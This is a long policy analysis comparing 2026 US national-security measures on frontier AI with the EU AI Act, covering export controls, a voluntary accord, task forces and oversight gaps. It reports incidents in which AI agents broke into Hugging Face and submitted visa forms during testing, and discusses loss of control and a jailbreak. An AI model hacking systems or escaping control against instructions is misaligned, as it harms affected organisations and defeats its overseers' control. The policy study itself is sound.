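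The Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group, thought the new scope covered only harms with a clear perpetrator. It compared this to ignoring whether an aircraft is safe and worrying only about who the pilot is. An AI system that malfunctions while running a water supply or electricity grid could do enormous damage with no criminal involved.

Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar, defends the security focus in The Regulatory Review's *Focusing AI Governance on Qualitative Capability Leaps*. He wants regulators to concentrate on cases where AI makes possible what was previously impossible or limited to a few well-resourced actors, such as designing a pathogen without scientific training. Existing law could then cover what he calls "boring AI", such as scheduling software and educational tutors, and small firms would avoid compliance costs that only large ones can afford. He also expects such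 rules to attract support from both American parties, which disagree about bias and content.

This is a good argument for putting new dangers first, but it doesn't support limiting the rules to attackers. Frazier's example of a new capability is software that infers a pregnancy or an illness from shopping and search records. A company may do this lawfully and without hostile intent. By the same reasoning, an AI system that escapes its developer's control would be a new danger whether or not an attacker caused the escape.

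Loss of control therefore falls outside the strict definition of security, because it needs no attacker. British ministers have treated it as a security risk anyway. Ten days after the Munich speech, Kyle (2025) wrote to the chair of a parliamentary committee that risks might come from "the models themselves" as well as from malicious actors, and that the country must not ignore them. MI5's annual update that October listed loss of control as a potential future threat, according to the House of Lords Library. When an MP asked how the government defines loss of control, Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, described models that behave in unintended or unforeseen ways. The AI Security Institute now describes its mission as giving governments a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI, and does not mention adversaries.

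The criticism was right about the announcement but has turned out largely wrong about British policy, at least on loss of control. In October 2026 Narayan went further and promised to amend a cyber security bill to protect organisations from "loss-of-control" risks. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*, the changes would cover the reporting of serious incidents and near misses. Until Parliament passes such a change, loss of control is included only because ministers have said so, and a later minister could drop it with another statement. The EU doesn't have to stretch a definition in this way, because its Code of Practice for frontier models names loss of control as one of four risks that developers must assess, alongside chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks and harmful manipulation.

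Officials who want loss of control over AI to count as a security issue can treat the AI as an enemy, or they can treat the loss of control as an accident that, like a pandemic, is big enough to threaten the state. The first approach points towards containment and kill switches, and the second adds design standards, near-miss reports and independent testing, which would be useful even if no AI system ever resisted its operators.

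Treating these dangers as security issues brings them money and expert staff. Bias and other everyday harms get less of both, although Kyle wrote in his letter that his department would continue to address bias through other programmes. Axios' *Untangling safety from AI security is tough, experts say* quotes the head of an AI security company who doubted the renaming would matter much, because he thought all earlier AI safety work had been largely ineffective.

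### How much risk is acceptable?

Security officials often take precautions against unlikely disasters that a product regulator might consider too expensive to prevent. They may also accept considerable risk from their own equipment if they believe a rival would otherwise get it first. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, by Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, is about this willingness to accept risk.

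Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped found risk analysis during the Cold War, separated measuring a risk, which is a job for engineers, from deciding how much of it to accept, which in a democracy is up to the public and its representatives. For nuclear power he proposed an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people, roughly the risk people accept in daily life, and a far lower target for designers. Engineers can then design systems to meet a numerical standard. In one standard scheme, a protective system at the lowest grade may fail up to 10% of the times it is needed, and one at the highest grade no more than 0.01%.

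No legislature has set such a number for AI. Khlaaf and West argue that AI companies use their own tests instead and describe them in terms borrowed from safety engineering. A "safety case", for instance, is traditionally an argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular setting. Companies now use the term for claims that a model will not cause a "large-scale catastrophe", without saying what probability of catastrophe would be unacceptable.

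Khlaaf and West argue that established defence standards are sound, and that armed forces are under pressure to adopt models that would fail them. They also claim that military practice can set precedents for civilian systems, so lower standards in defence could spread to policing, energy and border control.

The evidence for this last step is weak. The paper's source for the link between military and civilian standards is a 2018 presentation called "Nato use of civil standards", which, judging by its title, is about militaries adopting civilian standards rather than the reverse. Some of the best-known military methods to reach civilian industry also made it safer. Engineers at Bell Labs developed fault tree analysis, which traces a failure back to combinations of smaller faults, for the US Air Force's Minuteman missile in the early 1960s. Nuclear regulators later adopted it, and Khlaaf and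 West list it among the sound methods that AI companies neglect. There is also a legal barrier to military standards spreading, since an aviation authority, for example, doesn't have to certify an aircraft just because an air force flies it.

A security label could more plausibly weaken civilian safety testing through products that military and civilian buyers share. An army rarely flies the same aircraft as an airline, but it may well use nearly the same frontier model as a hospital or a bank. If a defence ministry in a hurry accepts the developer's testing, other buyers may treat that testing as sufficient, and the developer then has less reason to test further. This could happen even if no regulator lowers a standard. Nobody seems to have documented a case yet, so this is a risk rather than an established effect.

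Khlaaf and West dismiss the dangers that companies test for as speculative, but a year after their paper, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. That makes tests of what models can do more valuable than they allowed. The break-in doesn't supply the missing number, though, and their point that elected bodies should set it applies whether or not a model can hack.

### Which uses are exempt?

Governments that write AI rules generally exempt their own security services. Article 2(3) of the EU's AI Act excludes AI systems placed on the market, put into service or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The exemption applies "regardless of the type of entity", so it covers private contractors as well as armies. The article also leaves member states' national security powers unchanged.

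The Act excludes AI systems only if they are used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A system sold to both a spy agency and a bank stays under the Act, and a system built for an army comes under it if the police start using it for ordinary law enforcement. The exclusion also applies to AI systems, meaning finished applications, while the Act's rules for frontier developers apply to the underlying models. A company therefore can't exempt a model on general sale in Europe by also selling it to a military.

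The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with more members than the EU, opened its own AI convention for signature in 2024. Under Article 3(2), a country "shall not be required to apply this Convention" to activities that protect its national security interests. Those activities must still be consistent with international law, including human rights law, and respect the country's democratic institutions. Another clause excludes national defence entirely. The national security clause leaves a security service with more obligations on paper than the AI Act's exclusion does, but these mostly repeat duties the country already has under other treaties.

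Declaring AI a national security priority does not widen either exemption, because both depend on what an AI system is for. But a government that regards AI as a security matter will probably describe more of its projects that way, and officials are usually the first to decide whether the description fits. European judges can challenge those decisions. In 2020 the EU's Court of Justice ruled, in cases about bulk collection of phone and internet data, that invoking national security does not by itself exempt a state from EU law. The AI Act's exclusion is broad enough, however, to leave judges less room to intervene than they had in those cases.

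National security exemptions have some value for safety. They let a government laboratory study how a model might help an attacker without filing the results with a market regulator, and they let countries sign treaties that they would reject if their intelligence agencies had to comply in full. But they also leave the rules weakest where AI may be connected to weapons and surveillance. If loss of control is a real possibility, an autonomous system on a military network is one of the worst places for it to happen, and the AI Act would not apply there.

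### What the public and the courts can see

*The Double Black Box* (Deeks, 2025) explains why outsiders have particular trouble checking security agencies that use AI. The first black box is the secrecy around national security decisions. The second, inside it, is the AI system, whose reasoning even its users may not understand.

Secrecy and the opacity of AI together make it harder for the people who normally check the executive branch to do so. *Peering into the 'Double Black Box' of National Security and AI* (Patel, 2025), a book review, gives several examples. Government lawyers may be unable to trace the data behind an algorithm, especially if a contractor trained it. Members of Congress may not learn that an intelligence report came partly from an AI tool, or why an autonomous weapon failed, so they don't know which incidents to investigate. They also may not be eager to ask when both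 parties believe that AI will decide a contest with China.

Deeks writes about governments that use AI, but the problem applies fairly well to governments that regulate AI companies, where company secrecy is a third obstacle. Officials who restrict a model on security grounds can classify their reasons, the developer can treat its test results as trade secrets, and the model remains hard to understand even for people with full access to it.

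Courts give companies less help against security decisions than against an ordinary regulator. Judges tend to defer on security because they lack access to the government's intelligence and don't want to be responsible for a mistake. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), for example, the US Supreme Court held that an employment appeals board could not review the merits of a decision to deny someone a security clearance. British courts can hear secret evidence in closed sessions, where a security-cleared lawyer represents the excluded party but generally can't discuss the evidence with them after seeing it. This is better than no hearing, but a company would struggle to rebut a technical claim about its own model if its engineers couldn't know what the claim was.

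Louise Marie Hurel, writing for the British defence think tank RUSI, raises a similar concern about access. She accepts that some frontier models warrant security controls, but objects to a small group deciding who may use them, and when, on terms that others cannot see. The EU's AI Office can also demand access to models, but under published articles of a statute, whereas the American order of June 2026 uses a classified threshold to decide which models the government previews. Without a shared standard, each company negotiates alone, and one that has just been labelled a supply chain risk cannot easily refuse a "voluntary" request.

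Secrecy can also shut out other safety testers. In April 2026 AISI was the only government body outside the United States with access to Anthropic's Mythos, and it published its findings six days after the model was announced. By September the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until American officials had reviewed them, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. An American official said the government wanted to secure its own systems before sharing the models with partners, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. That is reasonable if a model can find unknown flaws in software. But AISI did not receive Mythos 5.1 as a result, and an expert second opinion is most useful before a dangerous model is in wide use.

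AISI had still been able to test GPT-6 Astra before its release, and in October Narayan said it could again examine the latest models. According to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*, he added that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

### Emergency powers and the people who check them

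A larger worry is that emergency powers could concentrate control of AI in a few hands and keep it there. Under the US National Emergencies Act, Congress can pass a resolution to end an emergency, but the president can veto it. In 2019, Trump vetoed both resolutions that Congress passed to end the emergency he had declared at the Mexican border.

This is more serious for AI than it would be for steel. A leader who wanted to misuse the state's power has always needed many soldiers and officials to cooperate, and some of them could refuse. If AI agents could do much of their work, a leader who controlled the best models would be less constrained by those refusals. A government that kept its own access to frontier AI but restricted everyone else's on safety grounds might therefore reduce the danger from terrorists while increasing the risk that it would abuse its own power.

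Defenders of the security route reply that government can be held in check even when it works in secret. Congress has intelligence committees whose members see classified material, Britain's Parliament has the Intelligence and Security Committee, and American agencies have inspectors general who investigate them from within. Courts also don't always defer to the executive on national security. When President Truman seized the steel mills in 1952 to keep them running during the Korean War, the Supreme Court ruled against him within two months.

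Patel concludes that governments can disclose more about their use of AI than people commonly assume, and her review contains some of the best evidence for this. Congress required the executive branch to review important decisions of the secret court that oversees foreign intelligence surveillance, and to release as much of them as it could. Although passages were blacked out, the public learned from these decisions how some surveillance programmes worked and whether agencies had obeyed the court.

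Deeks wants Congress to create a joint committee on AI and to adopt rules for high-risk AI modelled on those for covert operations and the use of armed force, including duties to notify legislators. Oversight of this kind works best on separate decisions that someone can report. Patel supports more reporting but doubts that the model fits, because an AI system may run in the background all day and produce thousands of outputs, and someone would have to define which of them counted as decisions. Legislators would also need staff who understood that definition, and Patel notes that the Trump administration was cutting oversight staff at the time.

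The reply therefore refutes the claim that security powers can't be checked, but it doesn't show that the existing checks are ready for AI. Inspectors and committees also tend to act after the event, so they are more useful for exposing an abuse than for preventing a dangerous release.

### One dangerous test result under both systems

Suppose a company is a month away from releasing a model. In a test, volunteers with little scientific training get much further with the model than without it when planning how to produce a dangerous pathogen.

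The EU's AI Act, the closest thing to product-safety law for frontier AI, requires the developer to assess and reduce risks of this kind. If the developer has signed the Code of Practice, it must report its assessment to the AI Office, part of the European Commission, before it puts the model on the market. The duty to report serious incidents would probably not apply, since nobody has been hurt. The Commission can demand documents and test the model itself or appoint independent experts to test it. If the evaluation raises serious and substantiated concern, the Commission can require the company to add safeguards or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. If the company refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

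The public might see a summary of the risk assessment, without the details that would help someone repeat the experiment. The company has a right to be heard and can challenge the Commission's decision in the EU's courts, which can cancel or change a fine. A worried citizen would find it hard to bring their own case. The main weakness is speed, because a month is short for gathering evidence, evaluating a model and hearing the company's side, and the Act's recall powers assume the model is already on the market. RUSI adds that companies are reluctant to give the AI Office access because it is a regulator.

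Under American security law, the company could show the government the model early, but the June 2026 order doesn't require it to. The threshold for that preview is classified, so an outsider can't tell whether a pathogen result would meet it. If officials learned of the test and were alarmed, the Commerce Department could issue a letter within days barring foreigners from using the model. Americans would lose access only if the company shut the model down for everyone, as Anthropic did in June.

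The government could keep its reasons for the order secret. The company would have few ways to appeal, because the Export Control Reform Act exempts the Commerce Department's decisions from the usual judicial review of agency action. The company could still argue in court that the order was unconstitutional or went beyond the statute. A European hospital that had lost access to the model overnight would have no realistic remedy.

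The security route is more likely to stop a release in time, but the product-safety route is better for determining whether the stop was justified. A legislature could combine them by letting an official halt a release immediately. The halt would expire after a few weeks unless a regulator confirmed it and gave reasons that a court could review. The most sensitive evidence, such as instructions for making a pathogen, could stay secret because neither route requires publishing it.

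*Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, published in The Indian Express, describes how testers at Britain's AISI sent a chatbot thousands of automated prompts until it gave them a recipe for anthrax. AISI shares such findings with the company, which tries to fix the problem and reports back. The New York Times, whose reporter watched the test, agreed to withhold the model's name for safety reasons, so its users had no way of knowing about the flaw. If the company had chosen not to fix it, AISI could not have ordered it to, because AISI is not a regulator.

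## What has the United States done since it took the national security route?

The executive branch took all the main federal steps on AI in 2026, and Congress wrote none into law. Only two of these steps imposed anything on an AI company against its will. The company was Anthropic both times, and officials did not apply a published safety standard that other developers could have followed in either case.

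### State laws first, then a supplier

On 9 January 2026, Attorney General Pam Bondi set up a task force whose main job was to challenge state laws that regulate AI, according to Baker Botts' briefing *Inside the DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force* (2026). Her memo, the Department of Justice's *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026), cited the president's view that American leadership in AI will promote "national and economic security and dominance across many domains". Trump had called for the task force in an executive order in December 2025, on the premise that a patchwork of state rules holds back innovation. A state that required developers to test their models therefore risked a federal lawsuit, and Congress had imposed no such requirement itself.

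The Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk during their dispute over military uses of AI, and Anthropic sued. In procurement law, that label refers to the danger that an adversary will sabotage a system or secretly build something unwanted into it, so it is an odd description of an American company that wants to limit what a customer does with its product.

The designation threatened Anthropic's military business and probably gave other developers a reason to accommodate military uses. It didn't require Anthropic to change or test its models.

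### A voluntary review and a compulsory cut-off

Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed officials in April, and on 2 June Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). The order sets out how the government can examine new models. The director of the National Security Agency, the country's electronic intelligence agency, uses a classified benchmark to decide which models are good enough at hacking to count as "covered frontier models". A developer can ask officials whether a model it is still building qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get the model, and can work with officials to choose those partners.

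Developers can stay out of the review scheme, since the order contains no penalty for doing so. Under Section 3(c), nothing in the scheme authorises a mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models.

The order is much stricter with federal agencies. It gave the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 30 days to issue binding directives on protecting civilian government systems. The Treasury had 30 days to form a clearinghouse where AI companies and infrastructure operators could voluntarily help the government find software flaws and coordinate repairs. Agencies also had to make defensive tools easier to get for rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities. This part of the order is easy to underrate, because patched software makes a hospital safer both from criminals who use AI and from AI agents that attack without being told to.

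Finally, the attorney general had to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. The White House text cites existing laws on identity fraud, hacking and wire fraud, and creates no new offence. This approach helps little when an AI agent breaks in without instructions.

Ten days later the administration issued the binding export control letter that led Anthropic to take Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline for about 18 days. According to RUSI, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick justified the letter by citing both concern about technologies essential to national security and a disagreement over a jailbreak, a way to get a model past its safeguards.

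Lutnick could block the two AI models without the June order because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 already gave his department the power. Violating the Act's controls can bring heavy fines and, if the violation is wilful, up to 20 years in prison. The administration had said it had no plan to license AI models, and blocking two of them within a fortnight did not legally contradict that.

Later that month, after meeting company heads at the G7 summit in France, Trump said Anthropic was no longer a national security threat. News also emerged that the White House and Anthropic were working on a framework for assessing how severe a model's flaws are. The government had therefore cut off access before it had an agreed way to judge the flaw it was worried about. Acting first can be right if a flaw is dangerous enough, but outsiders could not tell whether this one was, or what repair would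 justify lifting the ban.

The ban also left many useful tools available to attackers. RUSI cites Anthropic's account of a Chinese state-sponsored group that automated most of an operation against about thirty targets in late 2025. The group used a model already on the market and built its own software around it.

### The White House Accord

After the summer's incidents with AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic, discussion in Washington shifted towards how the models themselves behave. On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder, whose companies also build AI models, attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*.

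The signatories of the White House AI accord promised four layers of control. Each company will monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as the company intends (their alignment), during training and deployment. An internal team will check that this monitoring works, and so will an independent outside auditor or evaluator. A committee of independent board members will receive the reports and make sure the company fixes any problems. The monitoring covers cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, as well as unintended hacking, according to the text in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026).

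The government has almost no part in this. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the accord does not create a government-appointed auditor or specify a common way of testing. Each company picks its own auditor, and the findings go to its own board. US companies also choose and pay their financial auditors, but the law requires listed companies to have their accounts audited, and a public body sets auditing standards and inspects the auditors. The accord has no such legal requirement or public oversight.

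Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". Crowell & Moring (2026), in the legal overview *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord*, wrote that the White House had apparently moved in the opposite direction from the June order. That is true of the government's role, which shrank from examining models to endorsing promises. But the accord is broader than the order, because it covers biological and chemical dangers as well as hacking and applies while a company is still training a model.

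Trump called the accord "morally binding", but parts of it may also be legally enforceable. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, has long treated companies that break their published privacy promises as deceiving their customers. It could try the same approach with a company that advertised its audits under the accord and never carried them out. Nobody has tested this, and the company would be punished only for the false statement, however dangerous its model was, so it could avoid penalties by promising less.

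In the text quoted by The Western Journal, the signatories accept that it might one day make sense for governments to turn the four layers into binding rules.

### A task force with 120 days

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force in a social media post on 4 October. He put it under Jay Clayton, who had become director of national intelligence two months earlier. Clayton chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission, a financial regulator, in Trump's first term. His three deputies run the FTC, the Pentagon's technology research and the federal personnel office. Vice President JD Vance and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth are members, according to the Hindustan Times, and the former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice is an outside participant.

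This group is very senior, and it gives AI the attention from leaders that a national security priority should have. Its powers are much more limited. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, welcomed Clayton's appointment for bringing that attention, but said nobody knew what authority the role carried, or whether it included setting safety standards or reviewing the most advanced models, as quoted in MeriTalk's *Trump Stands Up Super Intelligence Force*.

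What is known of the charter suggests that the force will mainly give advice. It has 120 days, until about 1 February 2027, to deliver a report on AI risks, cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the possible effects of too much regulation. The force will look at finance, energy, transport, agriculture and emergency services, with particular attention to biological threats and the water supply. It will also consider whether the law should require AI companies to tell the government about security breaches, hacking incidents and attempts to get past a model's safeguards.

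The force adopted its charter at its first meeting, in mid-October, according to *Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026), an article on the conservative site RedState. It also commissioned a study from the president's council of science advisers on cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability". The last topic could include loss of control, although the phrase could equally mean control over who gets access to a model.

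In a Wall Street Journal interview reported in Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026), Clayton defended the aim of keeping America's lead. "The risk of not being first is high," he said, because falling behind would increase the dangers from adversaries and being first would help the country deal with them. His argument is reasonable for dangers from a rival's AI but weaker for a model that escapes its American developer, because the leading country would face that danger first.

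The force could also easily disappear. Its mandate lasts 120 days, and Trump's chief of staff, Susie Wiles, can extend it or hand the force's functions to another agency, according to N1's *Trump formirao posebne "Snage za superinteligenciju"*, which relays Politico's report on the charter.

### A task force of prosecutors

The Justice Department announced its own Super Intelligence Task Force on 5 November, based on a 13 October memo from Attorney General Todd Blanche. The memo targets misuse of AI by foreign states, international criminal organisations, fraudsters and other lawbreakers. The task force will organise the department's criminal and civil cases on AI, recommend priorities and write guidance for prosecutors, according to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force*. On request, prosecutors should notify the task force when they seek to open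 an AI case and again before they bring charges or settle. They can skip this in an emergency, as ExecutiveGov's *DOJ Stands Up Task Force to Counter AI Misuse* explains.

The new task force has absorbed Bondi's January task force, including its staff and open matters. The same office therefore coordinates cases against criminals who use AI and handles challenges to state AI laws. Under the memo, it should also advise on legislation that promotes innovation "without burdensome regulation".

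Stephen Weiss, an associate deputy attorney general and one of its leaders, described a somewhat broader aim. He said the department would press companies to maintain internal safeguards over how their systems behave, and would strengthen routine reporting of AI's risks. Prosecutors can do some of this by going easier on companies with good compliance programmes, as they already do with bribery and fraud. But this gives a company a reason to build safeguards only if it fears prosecution.

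### The December deadlines

On 3 December, members of the Super Intelligence Force met the accord's signatories and agreed dates for carrying it out. According to the White House statement quoted in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), by 31 December 2026 the companies will form their internal teams, hire outside auditors and announce a process for monitoring their models' alignment in critical areas. By 31 January 2027 they will have minimum standards for their internal controls. They also "will aim to" have a board committee meet by then to review their compliance.

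These dates improve on the September text, which had none. A company that has no auditor on January 1 will have publicly missed a deadline it agreed to. But missing a deadline still carries no penalty, and Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes Semafor's description of the accord as "nonbinding".

The auditors arrive a month before the companies have to finish the standards for the controls under audit. The companies' deadline falls at about the time that the Super Intelligence Force's report is due, so they may have settled what good practice is before the force recommends what the government should require. If the companies' standards are demanding, officials could turn them into rules quickly. But having those standards in place first could also make a stricter rule look like an attack on an arrangement that the White House helped to build.

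### The measures compared

| Measure in 2026 | Legal basis | Who it binds | Sanction for refusal | Can a successor reverse it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Litigation Task Force, 9 January | Attorney general's memo, under an executive order of December 2025 | Justice Department staff; its lawsuits target states | None for developers; a state can lose its law in court | Yes; the department absorbed it into a new body within a year |
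| Designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk | Procurement law | Military buyers and possibly their contractors | Lost business for Anthropic | Yes; the Pentagon can withdraw it, and a court can set it aside |
| Executive Order 14409, 2 June | The president's general authority | Federal agencies; developers only if they volunteer | None for developers | Yes, with a new order |
| Export control on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 12 June | Export Control Reform Act of 2018 | Anthropic | Fines and prison | Yes, by the Commerce Department alone |
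| White House Accord, 29 September, with deadlines of 3 December | None; a voluntary promise | Nobody in law; six companies gave their word | None in the accord | Yes, by ignoring it; the companies can also walk away |
| Super Intelligence Force, 4 October | Presidential announcement and a charter | Federal officials | None for developers | Yes; it lapses unless the chief of staff extends or moves it |
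| Justice Department task force, 5 November | Attorney general's memo | Federal prosecutors | None for developers beyond existing criminal and civil law | Yes, with a new memo |

### Fast, and easy to undo

The administration has acted quickly when it wanted to. The Commerce Department cut off Fable 5 faster than any regulator could have held a hearing. The June order came within about two months of Mythos, even though the late-May signing was postponed after the White House had invited top AI executives (Lennett, 2026, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*).

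The United States has been slower to address how the models behave. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July. The companies' first deadline for hiring outside auditors falls more than five months later, and the government's recommendations are due a month after that. This is still faster than the EU, which spent years on its AI Act, but companies have released several new frontier models in those months.

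Acting quickly also meant less preparation. Four people from the technology industry told Politico that companies had no general warning of the Super Intelligence Force before Trump posted about it, and the announcement surprised Congress too. The government had little reason to set up a committee without warning, although surprise is useful when it wants to stop a dangerous model.

The US record is weakest on legally binding measures. Only the export control imposed a direct legal order on a developer, and it lasted less than three weeks. But the voluntary measures may have more force in practice than their legal status suggests. RUSI points out that early cooperation with the government can help a company win contracts, and that since the June directive, companies know officials can turn requests into orders.

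This informal pressure is real, but it doesn't make safety enforceable. Officials can apply it to one company and spare another for the same conduct, and a company can relieve it by pleasing the White House without making its models any safer. Whether Anthropic counted as a threat, for example, changed with Trump's opinion. A rule with a published test would have given the company a clear standard to meet.

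A new president could undo every item in the table on the first day, as Trump did with Biden's order. Several have already been undone without a change of president. The accord, though voluntary, might last longest, because its auditors and board committees belong to the companies and would remain after an administration leaves. But companies also drop voluntary commitments, as Anthropic did with its pledge to pause.

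### Attackers first, loss of control later

Until the summer, federal action dealt almost entirely with people who might steal AI, misuse it or use it in attacks. The June order aims to protect systems from "external threats", and its threshold for review measures only skill at hacking. The export control depended on the user's nationality. Neither would have covered a model that could evade its developers' control but wasn't exceptionally good at cyberattacks.

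Testing hacking skill helps somewhat in assessing the risk of losing control of an AI agent, because an agent usually has to hack its way out of a secure system. But the government also needs to know whether a model would use that skill against instructions, which a skill benchmark can't show. A review shortly before a model reaches its first partners could also come too late to stop an incident like the attack on Hugging Face, where the agents broke out during OpenAI's own testing.

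The accord addresses both weaknesses by covering training as well as deployment and by committing companies to check that models don't break into systems unexpectedly. Washington's agenda did widen in the autumn to include AI that goes wrong without an attacker. The charter's references to incident reporting, the science advisers' study of "model control" and Weiss's remarks about safeguards on how systems behave are further signs of this.

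Federal action has still been stronger on foreign access than on loss of control. The only measure that carried a direct sanction against a developer dealt with foreign access, while loss of control appears in a voluntary accord and in studies that may lead to rules. No federal law or rule requires a developer to test whether it can still shut a model down, or lets an official stop a training run if the developer can't shut the model down.

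This was partly a choice. Trump dismissed the warnings about loss of control that Anthropic's Dario Amodei raised in September, blaming them on "negative forces", according to the Hindustan Times. He said the government could use the existing criminal and civil justice system to look for "BAD". Because he doubts the danger, he has little reason to create new powers against it, however highly he ranks the technology.

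### The "cop on the beat" and his critics

Clayton has made the best case for the administration's approach. On 17 October he said Americans want to know that the government is "the cop on the beat" and that it requires AI companies to deal with any harm they cause (MeriTalk, 2026). He said a company is "responsible" if its product hacks a website, and he rejected the idea that it can blame an autonomous system for acting on its own.

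His example was 20 incomplete visa applications that Anthropic's agents submitted through the State Department's website during testing between May and August. Clayton said the government immediately told Anthropic to help the affected organisations, patch their systems and prevent a repeat. He wants a fast and complete process for reporting such incidents, and the force is considering whether to make reporting mandatory for AI developers. He expects the rules to come from dialogue between companies and government, and has pointed to how the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Federal Reserve manage risk.

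One of his deputies, Scott Kupor, wants the government to be able to verify companies' safety claims. In MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*, he suggests that independent auditors could report to company boards while officials keep the ability to check compliance and take enforcement action. He relies on existing product liability and corporate responsibility laws to hold companies accountable. He opposes a general slowdown, arguing that there is "no magical kill switch" and that adversaries would carry on.

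These ideas are better than the administration's slogans about AI suggest. Incident reports could alert officials to a pattern before it leads to a disaster, and Kupor's version of auditing would supply the public half that the accord lacks. His argument about adversaries is a reason not to slow down, but it doesn't count against reporting or audits, which would delay developers far less.

However, Clayton's metaphor describes powers the government mostly doesn't have yet. A police officer can act when someone refuses to cooperate, but in the visa case Clayton described telling Anthropic what to do and named no power he could have used if the company had refused. Existing liability law could make Anthropic pay for damage, but 20 unfinished forms cause hardly any, so a lawsuit would achieve little. A reporting duty is meant to cover near misses like this one.

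Democrats in Congress attacked the force on these grounds. Representative Lori Trahan told CNN that it lacked a durable strategy authorised by Congress. Representative Josh Gottheimer questioned whether it would produce concrete protections or serve as a public relations exercise. Both belong to the opposition and spoke in the first weeks, before the force had done much. Gottheimer's criticism is somewhat weaker now, because the December deadlines are at least concrete, but Trahan's is as strong as it was. The Democrats' gains in the midterm elections also give them more power to find out what the companies and the White House have agreed, and Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) predicts that the new Democratic majorities will start investigations.

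Mandatory incident reporting is the administration's best chance to answer both of them. The force's brief includes what the government can do with its existing powers, and Biden's 2023 order used the Defense Production Act to demand safety information from developers. Trump could do something similar within weeks of receiving Clayton's report, as long as the Act is still in force. Companies would then have to report incidents whether or not they had signed the accord. But the duty would still rest on a president's order, so only a law passed by Congress would meet Trahan's objection.

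## Have other states reached binding rules by another route?

Congress has passed no law on frontier AI, but the European Union, California, New York and Illinois have, and none of them did it by treating AI as a national security priority. Britain's prime minister speaks of AI as a danger to the country and will chair the Cabinet committee that deals with it, yet no British statute sets safety requirements for frontier developers. On the face of it, national security status is neither necessary nor sufficient for binding rules. How much this counts against the theory of change depends on what the rules require and whether anyone enforces them.

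### Europe regulates a product

The EU's treaties leave national security to the member states, so EU lawmakers could hardly have regulated AI as a national security matter. They based the AI Act mainly on Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which lets them replace differing national rules with common ones so that products can move freely between countries. EU laws on toys, lifts and medical devices work the same way. A manufacturer must meet the common requirements to sell in the single market, and can then sell throughout it.

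The EU AI Act's duties for frontier AI were a late addition. The European Commission's 2021 proposal dealt mostly with particular uses of AI, such as software that screens job applicants. After ChatGPT appeared, the European Parliament wanted duties for the developers of the underlying models too. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy argued for codes of conduct instead, when France and Germany each had a promising AI company to protect. The final rules were lighter than Parliament had wanted, but they were binding, and Parliament approved the Act in March 2024 by 523 votes to 46. The Act won this cross-party support without anyone having to rank AI with defence, although the part that covers frontier models was nearly dropped because of worries about industrial competition.

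The Act divides general-purpose models into two tiers. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) summarises the duties. Every developer of such a model must prepare technical documentation, tell companies that build on the model what it can and can't do, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Developers of models with "systemic risk" have to do more:

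- evaluate the model, including with organised attempts to find its weaknesses
- assess and reduce the risks
- document serious incidents and report them
- protect the model and the hardware it runs on from cyberattack

The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk once its developer has used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations to train it, a threshold that frontier models passed some time ago. These extra duties apply even if the developer releases the model under an open licence. They also apply to developers based outside the EU if they offer the model there. The duties began on 2 August 2025, but developers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market by then.

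The Commission's powers to demand documents, test a model and order its recall took effect on 2 August 2026, as Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. If a developer answers an Article 91 request inadequately, the Commission can evaluate the model under Article 92, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

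Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a developer that intentionally or negligently breaks one of its duties, ignores an information request or gives a misleading answer, refuses access for an evaluation, or disobeys an order to restrict or recall a model. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover, which would be €600 million for a company with a turnover of €20 billion. On paper, then, the Act meets both conditions for enforceable safety, since a public authority can check what a developer does and penalise a refusal.

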